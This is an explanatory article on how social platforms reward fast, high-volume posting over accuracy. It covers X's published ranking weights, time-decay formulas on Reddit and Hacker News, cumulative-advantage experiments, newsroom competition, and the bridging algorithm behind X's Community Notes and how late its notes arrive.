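# How Online Platforms Reward Speed and Volume over Accuracy

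## What do engagement metrics count, and who earns from them?

An engagement metric counts or predicts how many people like, reply to, repost, click on or stop to look at a social media post. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and similar platforms use these metrics to choose which posts each user sees, and some also use them to decide what to pay the people who post. More than 5.5 billion people use social media, for an average of nearly two and a half hours a day, according to the psychologist Jay Van Bavel in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). The metrics don't measure accuracy, so a false post written quickly can get far more engagement than a correct one that took longer.

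On the night of the Los Angeles mayoral primary, June 2, 2026, the results pages of several news outlets added about 24,000 votes to the count at about 8:35 but none to the total of Spencer Pratt, the leading Republican. Observers posted screenshots on X as proof of fraud. *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026), a PolitiFact fact check, found that Pratt had gained 21,870 votes in that update, more than either main rival. The Associated Press, whose automated feed supplies the outlets' figures, had loaded one group of candidates first and Pratt's group a minute later. The second update drew far less attention than the first, according to the Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). Renée DiResta, who writes about online rumours, went through X's public data a week later and counted 29 posts making the claim, with about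 25 million views in total (*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, 2026). Contributors to Community Notes, X's system of crowd-written corrections, had drafted 60 notes on those posts, 51 of which debunked the claim. X displayed none of the 60, because a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree, and the raters split.

In October 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a claim that voter turnout in parts of Henrico County, Virginia, had exceeded registration in 2020. The county explained the discrepancy the next day. NBC Bay Area reported that Musk's post received 26.7 million views and the county's reply 102,000, a difference of about 260 times. Musk also has a far larger following than the county, so the gap reflects who was speaking as well as which version was more exciting.

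### How attention becomes revenue

Explanations of this business usually begin with a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and the blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints the surrounding passage. He compared information to rabbits. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female, and as rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce and someone has to decide which rabbits get it. Information likewise consumes its recipients' attention, so more information makes attention scarcer and its allocation more important. Simon also pointed out that the burden falls mostly on the reader, who spends hours as well as money on a newspaper.

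Simon advised organisations to use systems that absorb more information than they put out, to save people's time. An advertising business has a reason to do the opposite, because it gathers attention with posts that mostly cost it nothing and sells some of that attention to advertisers. This arrangement is now commonly called the attention economy. The business's revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by the average price of an ad.

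Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, about 98 percent of its $60.8 billion in total revenue (Meta, 2026). It showed 14 percent more ads than a year earlier at an average price 12 percent higher. Together these increases imply growth of about 28 percent, close to the 27 percent growth in advertising revenue that Meta recorded. An average of 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in June, so advertising revenue came to roughly $16.50 per person for the quarter, or 18 cents a day. In the third quarter, Meta took in $64.6 billion, 26 percent more than a year before (Meta, 2026). Someone who stays ten minutes longer sees more ads, and the accuracy of the posts between them is not part of the revenue calculation.

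Websites and people who post also earn from engagement. In September 2025, after the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, an account posing as a Nevada television station helped spread a false accusation against a Canadian man, and one X post repeating it drew nearly 3 million views. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) described how websites publish claims about such breaking stories before reliable information is available, hoping to rank high in search results and collect a few pennies in advertising from each visitor. People who post can gain followers, sponsors and, on some platforms, direct payouts. Several of the accounts that spread the Los Angeles rumour had been paid by prediction markets, which are sites where people bet on events, to post about the election. One of these markets, Kalshi, eventually asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the result. DiResta remarks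 that the people who write and rate Community Notes are unpaid.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, disputes that these incentives leave platforms indifferent to truth. It argues that accuracy has commercial value because advertisers do not want their products next to demonstrably false claims and users who feel misled will eventually leave. It cites X's investment in Community Notes as evidence. This reasonably explains why a company would want a reputation for accuracy, but it explains less about any single post, because the platform earns money from the ads long before an advertiser complains or a user leaves.

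### What each number records

The common metrics differ in how much effort they take from the user, and therefore in what a high number means.

| Metric | What the platform counts | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Times a post appears on a screen | How far the post reached | Whether anyone read or believed it |
| Likes | Taps on a button of approval | That something in the post pleased people | Whether they liked the claim, the joke or the author |
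| Replies | Comments under a post | That people had something to say | Agreement or protest |
| Reposts | Times users pass a post on to their own followers | How a post spreads | Whether the sharer read it or endorses it |
| Clicks | Times users open a link, picture or profile | That the headline or image aroused curiosity | Whether the content repaid it |
| Dwell time | Seconds a user spends looking at a post | Interest among people who press nothing | Fascination, confusion or disgust |
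| Watch time | Seconds of a video that users play | How long the video held its viewers | Whether they were glad to have watched |
| Daily active users | People who open the service on a given day | The size of the audience and its habits | How long they stayed, and why |

A platform can collect everything in this table from its own servers. To record whether a post is true, it would have to compare the post with an outside source, such as the county's vote records. Data on users' taps and pauses doesn't include that comparison.

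Engagement numbers can mislead even as measures of popularity. Pratt's campaign relied on viral clips, but DiResta points out in *Red Mirage, Blue Shift, Online Cope* that 3 million views mean only that a clip did well online, presumably with many viewers who live nowhere near Los Angeles. Daily active users, the figure investors watch, is an estimate. Meta says in a securities filing that it uses internal data on account activity and counts people who visited at least one of its apps. Someone who sends one WhatsApp message therefore counts as much as someone who scrolls through Instagram all evening.

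### Velocity, volume and accuracy

Velocity covers both how soon a post appears after an event and how fast it then gathers reactions. Both matter because posts get most of their views and engagement in their first hours, according to ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD also found that among misleading posts that received a Community Note, the median delay before the note was more than 15 hours.

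Volume is the number of posts that an account, or a whole platform, produces in a given time. On April 25, 2026, a gunman attacked the White House Correspondents' dinner in Washington. The Miami Herald's *Rumors and speculation swirl online after shooting at media dinner* reports that by midday the next day the word "staged" had appeared in more than 300,000 posts on X, some of which rejected the theory that the attack was staged. A count of posts measures how much people are talking about a claim, including those who deny it.

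A post is accurate if its claims are true, but the answer depends on which claim one checks. The Los Angeles screenshots were genuine, since news sites had shown Pratt with no new votes. The statistics were also sound, because a candidate with 28 percent of the earlier count has practically no chance of getting no votes from the next 24,000 ballots. The error was believing that the county had counted such a batch. According to DiResta, an AI tool that drafts Community Notes for people to edit at first confirmed that the screenshot was real but did not check the accusation.

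Clarity is separate from accuracy. The claim "0 out of 24,000" is very clear but false, and giving the true account requires explaining a data feed, two groups of candidates and a one-minute gap.

Nuance is a separate quality, and it means keeping the qualifications that would change what a sensible reader concludes. After the shots at the dinner, CNN reported that a Secret Service agent had said the gunman was dead. The network says it told viewers that the information was unverified. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima describes how the report spread. One influencer posted "The shooter is dead" with a selfie. Another, a comedian, heard the news from her mother, who was watching CNN. She said in her video that she wasn't sure of it, but the on-screen caption stated it as fact. The gunman was alive and in custody. A post can also lose nuance without becoming false, as when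 someone presents a preliminary finding as settled and it later turns out to hold.

### Rating the source instead of the claim

Researchers who want to measure accuracy on a platform face millions of posts, and checking one properly can take a professional several hours. Many therefore judge posts by the websites they link to. They count links to low-credibility sources, which are websites that fact-checkers or rating services have judged to publish false claims often.

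Judging claims by their source often works. After a military helicopter collided with an airliner over Washington in January 2025, posts falsely claimed that a transgender National Guard pilot had been flying the helicopter, and she had to publish a "proof of life" video. A fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP, *Transgender woman misidentified as pilot in Washington DC helicopter crash*, traced the claim to two websites. A rating service had already marked one as unreliable, and a French intelligence unit had identified the other as part of a pro-Russian network. Researchers who flagged links to either site would have caught the false claim without examining it.

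A source-based count would have caught neither of the 2026 cases, because the Los Angeles screenshots came from reputable news organisations and the report of the gunman's death came from CNN. Posts of screenshots or selfies usually contain no link, so the count leaves them out. The method also counts a true article on a disreputable site as misinformation. Across a large number of links, these errors may matter little when comparing, say, two groups of users. They are more serious for breaking news, because well-rated outlets publish false claims in haste, and a study that relies on source ratings will probably miss many of them.

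### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Suppose a call centre manager notices that the best staff handle the most calls per hour, and starts paying a bonus for calls per hour. Staff hurry callers off the line, the callers ring back with the same problem, and the number of calls handled rises while the service gets worse.

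Likes and views were a rough but useful sign of what people enjoyed while little depended on them. When exposure and income follow from the count, people have a reason to post whatever raises it. The day after the dinner shooting, the influencer Mario Nawfal posted a collection of unfounded theories about the attack and wrote at the end that he believed none of them. The post received more than 300,000 views, so anyone using view counts to judge how informative posts are would have rated it a success. According to the Miami Herald's account of the rumours, this kind of attention brings followers and, on platforms that share revenue, larger payments, whether or not the person posting believes the claims.

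### Chronological and ranked feeds

How much engagement metrics affect a post's visibility depends on the kind of feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and needs no metrics. A ranked feed draws on a larger pool of posts, often including some from accounts the user has never followed. In engagement-based ranking, the platform predicts how the user will react to each post and puts those with the strongest predicted reactions at the top. Platforms use different formulas to combine these predictions.

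Suppose a user follows an influencer who posted a rumour two hours ago and a local newspaper that posted a correction five minutes ago. A chronological feed shows the correction first, but a ranked feed shows the rumour first if the platform predicts that this user is more likely to reply to it, repost it or linger over it.

Amplification is the extra exposure that a post gets from ranking. Researchers have to measure it against a baseline, most often the chronological feed, which itself favours recent and frequent posters. An account that posts forty times a day takes up twenty times as much of a chronological feed as one that posts twice.

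## How does a feed turn predicted reactions into a ranking?

X is the only major social network that has published code from its recommendation system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its default feed, "For You", is therefore the best available example of engagement-based ranking. The company released the first version of the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and a rewritten version in January 2026. On August 13, 2026, it added most of what the rewritten version had lacked, including the numbers that set how much each reaction counts. The code base grew 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

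### Gathering posts and predicting reactions

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, describes what happens when a user opens X. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It turns the user's recent behaviour into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Thunder, Phoenix and some smaller sources together produce a few thousand candidates. X discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts past an age limit.

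A second part of Phoenix then estimates how the user would react to each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it produces a separate probability for each reaction, such as liking the post, replying, reposting it, copying its link, following its author, muting the author or reporting the post. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty of these predictions. Peter Mick, who reads each new release of the code, counts 31 scores in the early December 2026 version (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

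Phoenix scores each post based on the user's history, independently of the other candidate posts. This lets X store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. It also means a rumour's predicted reactions stay the same whether or not a correction is among the candidates.

### The weighted sum

X combines the predictions by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

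score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … + (weightₙ × probabilityₙ)

For dwell time, the feed uses the predicted number of seconds instead of a probability. Reactions that suggest displeasure have negative weights, so they lower the score.

| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | no separate weight |
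| Quote | no separate weight | 5 |
| Share by direct message | no separate weight | 5 |
| Share by copied link | no separate weight | 20 |
| Each second of dwell time | no separate weight | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, jointly with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | see above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The August column matches the table that Foreground Digital copied from X's repository in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and the figures in a Russian report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). For the positive reactions, it also matches the Business Insider figures summarised in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026).

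The weights change often. When Twitter first published its formula, a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. The company soon halved that. Since August, X has raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and steadily lowered the weight of "not interested", which reached −55.72 in early December, according to Mick. The clearest difference between 2023 and 2026 is the shift from replies to private sharing.

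According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect how common a reaction is as well as how much X values it. Few people copy links, so the predicted probability is tiny, and a small weight would leave it with almost no influence on the score. So although a copied link has forty times the weight of a like, X doesn't necessarily value it forty times as much.

The same mistake produced the most widely repeated claim about the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Antipov reports that X's engineers added an explanation to the code the next day, saying that the weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. For an average post, then, the predicted report subtracts less than half of what the predicted like adds. Even Foreground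 Digital, which clearly explains that the system predicts reactions rather than counting them, writes that one report outweighs a big pile of likes.

Actual reports have some effect because Phoenix learns from past behaviour. According to Antipov, a report influences ranking mainly for people who behave like the reporter, and only if the reporter saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

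### Two posts about one vote count

The table compares two invented posts about the Los Angeles count described earlier, for a viewer who reads long posts and seldom argues online. One post explains in two hundred words why Spencer Pratt seemed to gain no votes. The other shows the screenshot with the words "Zero out of 24,000. Explain that." The probabilities are also invented, but the weights are those of August 2026.

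| Reaction | Weight | Explanation: prediction | Adds | Provocation: prediction | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.3% | 0.015 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Dwell time | 0.004 per second | 25 seconds | 0.100 | 6 seconds | 0.024 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
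| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.008% | −0.019 |
| **Score** | | | **0.156** | | **0.107** |

The explanation ranks higher, mostly because the viewer is likely to spend 25 seconds on it. The size of this advantage is uncertain because dwell time's actual contribution depends on how Phoenix scales its predictions.

For a viewer who enjoys arguments and skims long posts, the predicted chance of a reply to the provocation might rise from 2 to 5 percent, and the predicted time spent on the explanation might fall from 25 seconds to 10. If nothing else changes, the provocation now scores 0.257 and the explanation 0.096.

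The ranking depends on the weights as much as on the viewer. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5 and the other weights unchanged, the provocation would rank first even for the patient reader, by 0.277 to 0.182. X currently raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If both posts came from accounts the patient reader follows and is followed by, the provocation would again rank first, by 0.407 to 0.201.

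Negative reactions can reverse the order again. If the patient reader's chance of pressing "not interested" on the provocation rose from one in a thousand to four in a thousand, the provocation's original score of 0.107 would fall below zero. The heavy weight on negative feedback is the formula's main protection against posts that annoy people, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* counted it as a strength of the 2023 version. But it does little against a false post that pleases its audience, because such a post draws very little negative feedback.

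The sum has no term for accuracy. If the county really had left one candidate out of a batch of votes, the provocation would be accurate and the explanation false, but every number in the table would stay the same as long as viewers reacted the same way. Accuracy can affect the score only when viewers recognise an error and respond to it, and the formula handles some of those responses badly. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* points out that the 2023 formula gave an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. The August weights also contain a single figure for replies, so an expected correction raises the score of the post it would correct. A Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest.

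### After the sum

X adjusts the scores before it builds the feed. If a post's negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, which places it below every post with a positive balance. X can also move one little-seen post by an author with a small following up to around fifteenth place as a trial. In August the limit was 1,000 followers. Mick reports that by December it was 50,000 and X tried new posts only on strangers who read the posts' language. Actual early likes help decide which post gets the trial, although the main formula ignores such counts.

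Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep three quarters of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Repeated posts by the same author lose part of their score. A last step penalises posts that resemble one another, which adds variety but slightly lowers the total score.

X then selects 50 posts and shows about 35. It selects extra because some may fail a separate set of visibility rules, which are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A post that X's spam detector wrongly flags can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. This difference makes sense because hiding a post by someone the user follows does more harm than failing to recommend one by a stranger. Finally, X may reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside material it considers safe for brands.

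These rules cover spam, malicious links, hateful and violent speech, impersonation and similar problems. The closest they come to addressing accuracy is a label for posts that breach X's civic integrity policy, which concerns elections. That label can confine a post to its author's page. X has also begun to label posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards its ranking. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because the public code doesn't include the final switch. If it is, "Zero out of 24,000. Explain that." might lose 0.100 of its 0.107 points with the patient reader. The post would lose them for asking for replies, whether or not it was accurate.

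### What X withheld and what other platforms disclose

The August release addressed some earlier complaints. NYU's centre had found that the 2023 code lacked model weights, key parameters and the data, though a separate file gave the reaction weights. After the January 2026 release, Dataconomy quoted Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social networks for an EU-funded project, as saying that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Roberg reported in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that an update in May did not compile because it referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a file that X had left out.

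X has now published the weights, but the version of Phoenix it released is a small demonstration model of about three gigabytes. The model that ranks real feeds is larger, and X has not said by how much. Outsiders therefore know the weights in the formula but can't reproduce the probabilities, and the example of the two viewers shows that the probabilities can decide the order. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* also found that X withheld the instructions it gives to an AI model that looks for reply spam, so that spammers could not work around them. An anonymous inventory, *What's missing*, adds that X left out the advertising auction and replaced several cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. Nobody outside the company can check that X runs the code it published.

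Onyx still learned from the release that the spam check skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and doesn't apply to government accounts or accounts with a high internal reputation score. X had not mentioned these exemptions in its announcement.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube describe their systems in words. In 2023 Meta published 22 "system cards", which explain how parts of Facebook and Instagram choose posts and which signals they use, but not how much weight each signal gets. TikTok's 2020 explanation of its For You feed lists likes, shares, comments, video details and account settings. The only comparison it makes is that watching a longer video to the end counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. YouTube said in 2021 that it uses clicks, watch time, shares, likes, dislikes and surveys in which viewers rate videos, again without numbers. European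 Union law requires large platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, but Onyx found nothing in it that requires them to publish prompts, model weights or code.

Leaks have revealed more detail than these descriptions. Internal Facebook documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021 showed that the company gave a like one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. The same year, the New York Times obtained a TikTok document with a simplified formula that multiplied predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time by set values and added the results. Both formulas are now old, and the companies have surely changed the numbers. But they suggest that weighted sums are common in the industry, even though only X shows its formula to the public.

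### What happens when popularity weighs more

A platform will presumably choose weights that suit its business. In their 2025 paper *Ranking for Engagement*, Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Francesco Sobbrio model the consequences mathematically. In the model, users arrive one after another and see a ranked list of items. They are more likely to click an item if it ranks high and fits what they already believe, and they may then like or share it. The platform keeps updating the ranking and decides how much a like or share counts.

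Suppose that, of 100 readers, 70 with moderate views click on an accurate article and 30 with strong views click on a slanted, false one. The moderate readers like one in ten of the articles they read, and the others like six in ten, so the accurate article gets 70 clicks and 7 likes, and the false one gets 30 clicks and 18 likes. If the platform ranks by clicks alone, the accurate article comes first. If it counts each like as five clicks, the false article comes first, with 120 points to 105. Some later readers then click on the false article because it is at the top, which strengthens its position.

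In the full model, raising the weight on likes and shares increases engagement, but it also moves what people read further from the truth and pushes groups with different beliefs further apart. Personalizing the ranking adds to the polarization. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to choose a weight that leaves its users worse informed, even if it doesn't want to misinform them.

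The result depends on which users react. If both groups in the example liked one article in ten, the accurate article would stay ahead however much a like counted. The model assumes that people with more extreme views react more readily, and its conclusion about truth holds only where those people also prefer less accurate items. It also simplifies ranking. Its users respond to a list shaped by earlier users' behaviour, while X makes a separate prediction for each viewer, though X's predictions also come from a model trained on past reactions.

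Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio studied a 2018 change in which Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" and gave comments and shares more weight. Survey data from Italy and the United States suggest that ideological extremism and hostility between political camps may have risen as a result. The effect of the change is hard to separate from that of other political events at the time, and the surveys did not measure whether people became worse informed.

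## Why does being first pay, and can corrections catch up?

X's weighted sum can only compare posts that have already been published. If a false claim appears at noon and the correction at five o'clock, people can see the claim for five hours before the correction exists, and the reactions the claim gathers in that time affect how many people see it afterwards. How much this head start helps depends partly on how the platform treats a post's age.

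### How a post's age enters the ranking

Reddit and Hacker News, two sites where users submit links and vote on them, have used formulas simple enough to work through by hand. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, Reddit's older "hot" formula, which Coderwall copied from the site's code, comes to:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time ÷ 45,000)

Posting time is measured in seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005. The score uses the logarithm of net votes, so going from 1 vote to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. A post made 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later starts one point higher, which is equal to a tenfold difference in votes. A post from 8:00 a.m. with 1,000 net votes therefore ties with one from 8:30 p.m. with 100, and with one from 9:00 the next morning with 10.

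A post's score doesn't fall as it ages, but newer posts start with higher scores and push it down the page. If a rumour posted at noon collects 1,000 net votes, a correction posted at five needs only about 400 to match its score, because being five hours newer adds 0.4 points. Reddit stopped publishing its code in 2017, so its formula may have changed since. Raykar (2026), in *How the Lobsters front page works*, describes a similar formula in the code of Lobsters, a smaller site about computing.

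In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Evan Miller explains why a site would rank stories by adding the logarithm of votes to a measure of time. The best place on the page should go to a story that the visitor will probably like and probably hasn't seen. Votes are evidence that the visitor will like it. If visitors reload the page at random times, the chance that one of them hasn't visited since the story appeared shrinks exponentially with the story's age. Multiplying the two chances and taking the logarithm turns this exponential into a fixed deduction per hour. The age term therefore spares regular visitors links they have probably already seen, and it would do so even if every story were equally good.

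Hacker News uses a steeper penalty. In the version that *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) worked out:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

In Hacker News's ranking formula, the exponent on age is larger than the one on votes, so every story eventually sinks. A one-hour-old story with 101 votes scores about 5.5. A ten-hour-old story needs about 2,260 votes for the same score, more than twenty times as many. On the old Reddit, a nine-hour gap required only about five times the votes. Hacker News also heavily penalised stories it classed as controversial once they passed 40 comments. On X, by contrast, an expected reply raises a post's score.

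The weighted sum that X has published to score posts does not include a post's age. As of August 2026, X discards posts more than 48 hours old before scoring the rest.

All of these rules favour newer posts, so on their own they would help a correction overtake the original claim. The first post's advantage comes from what users do while it has no competition.

### How early reactions lead to later ones

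Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. People notice and choose what others have already chosen, so a small early lead grows. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured it in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, listened to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and could download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

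Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the eight outcomes came from chance and from people's influence on one another. Hits were bigger and flops smaller in the worlds with visible download counts than in the group without them, and the hits differed from world to world. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. These effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads, the arrangement most like a ranked feed.

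Quality still mattered. The songs that the uninfluenced group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Many songs that falsely appeared popular then became popular. The very best songs recovered over time, but people downloaded less music overall.

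These experiments suggest that whichever version arrives first gets an advantage, which a better version slowly reduces if people keep looking for long enough. The results don't imply that a false claim beats a true one, because the experiments used songs, which are a matter of taste.

Comment threads also reward early posts. According to *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, part of the documentation for Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, Reddit's usual ordering of comments ignores time, so early comments collect the votes and later ones sit unseen at the bottom. It cites an analysis in which nearly all the top comments were among the first posted. Lemmy instead puts new comments near the top for about a day. Quality News' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* proposes judging a story by how many votes it gets compared with what an average story would get in the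 same positions on the page, so that an early run at the top no longer counts as proof of merit.

### How quickly attention moves on

A late correction also has to reach people before they lose interest in the subject. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tracked the 50 most-used hashtags on Twitter from 2013 to 2016. The average time a hashtag stayed in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 in 2016. Hashtags peaked about as high as before, but rose and fell more steeply. The researchers saw similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales and in phrases from a century of books, but not in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic. Their explanation is that people have limited attention and producers fill it faster. A mathematical model built on that idea reproduces the pattern, so the explanation is plausible, but the model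 does not rule out others, such as changes in who used Twitter.

News coverage may have sped up as well. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, whose study of tweets comes next, cite a 2020 finding that press coverage of large corporate scandals faded faster after social media emerged.

The time scale is even shorter for a single post. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to get half of its first day's views. In a larger sample, new views peaked on average 72 seconds after posting, and most tweets got only a handful of views. Viral posts keep getting views for longer, and they matter most for the spread of false claims.

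### The race between newsrooms

Professional news organisations face the same time pressure. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud, in *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), collected everything that French news media published online in 2013 and grouped the articles by event. For a quarter of the stories, another outlet published its own version within four minutes of the first report. Many of these versions copied text from the original. An outlet that spends a week on an exclusive may therefore have it to itself for only a few minutes. Cagé and colleagues also found that outlets that produced more original material tended to attract more readers, which offsets some of this loss.

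An example with invented numbers shows how the reward for being first affects checking. An editor has a tip that is 80 percent likely to be true, and an hour of checking would settle whether it is. Publishing first brings 100 units of readership, and publishing second brings 30. Publishing a false story loses 200 units of reputation.

Publishing at once has an expected gain of 100 − (0.2 × 200) = 60. If no rival has the tip, checking first is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the editor checks. If there is an even chance that a rival will publish within the hour, a confirmed story is worth only 65 on average. Checking is then worth 0.8 × 65 = 52, so the editor publishes unchecked. If the rival is still a risk but the loss from a false story is 300 units instead of 200, publishing at once is worth only 40, so the editor checks before publishing.

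Economists disagree about which of these forces is stronger. In Sara Shahanaghi's model, *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, outlets sometimes publish without confirmation because a rival may be about to, and one outlet's report makes the others readier to follow because they treat it as evidence. Ayush Pant and Federico Trombetta, in *The Newsroom Dilemma* (2019), find that competition can also improve reporting, because readers who can compare several outlets learn sooner which ones make mistakes. The models differ mainly in how much a mistake harms the outlet that makes it. A newspaper can lose subscribers over a mistake, while an anonymous account that posts about breaking news loses little. In the example above, an editor with no reputation at stake would publish every time.

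### How Community Notes chooses a correction

If speed makes errors more likely, it matters how quickly corrections follow. The most thoroughly studied correction system is X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if its formula classifies it as helpful. Other notes keep the status "needs more ratings" or become "not helpful". X locks the status after two weeks.

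A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which posts get notes. X uses bridging instead, which means favouring content that people who usually disagree both approve of. *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out the formula, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings across the system. The second, iᵤ, is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. The last term measures shared viewpoint. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, each rater and each note has a position f on a line with zero in the middle. If the rater and note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they are on opposite sides, it falls. The remaining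 term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

A program infers where raters stand by finding the values of all these terms that best reproduce their ratings, so people who tend to rate alike end up close together. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting positions closely match the political left and right. In the 2022 version, a note with an iₙ of at least 0.40 became public, and one at −0.08 or below was labeled "not helpful".

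Suppose 900 raters stand at +1 and 100 at −1, all equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2. The first note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the large camp and 0.1 from the small one. The second gets 0.7 from both. The first note has the higher overall average, 0.82 to 0.70. But the formula gives it a position of 0.4 and an iₙ of only 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. The second note gets a position of 0 and an iₙ of 0.5, so X would show it and keep the first hidden.

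The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls every note's score, iₙ, towards zero, and a few ratings aren't enough to outweigh it. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it. This stops a handful of friends from getting a note shown on their own, but it also delays notes.

Bridging measures agreement, and it works as a test of accuracy only when raters on both sides respond to evidence. They often do. In a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97 percent were entirely accurate. The R Street Institute has cited this figure for published notes in general, but vaccine claims are unusually easy to check against medical sources. Bridging works less well when people disagree about the facts themselves. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, cites a report in which 74 percent of accurate notes on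 the 2024 US election stayed hidden. A note can stay hidden despite dozens of mostly favourable ratings because the favourable ones come from one side.

### How late the notes arrive

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) covers 237,677 English-language posts that received at least one proposed note between October 2022 and June 2024. X showed only 10.1 percent of the notes. The visible notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post, and the average was 61.4 hours because some came days late. Posts with visible notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

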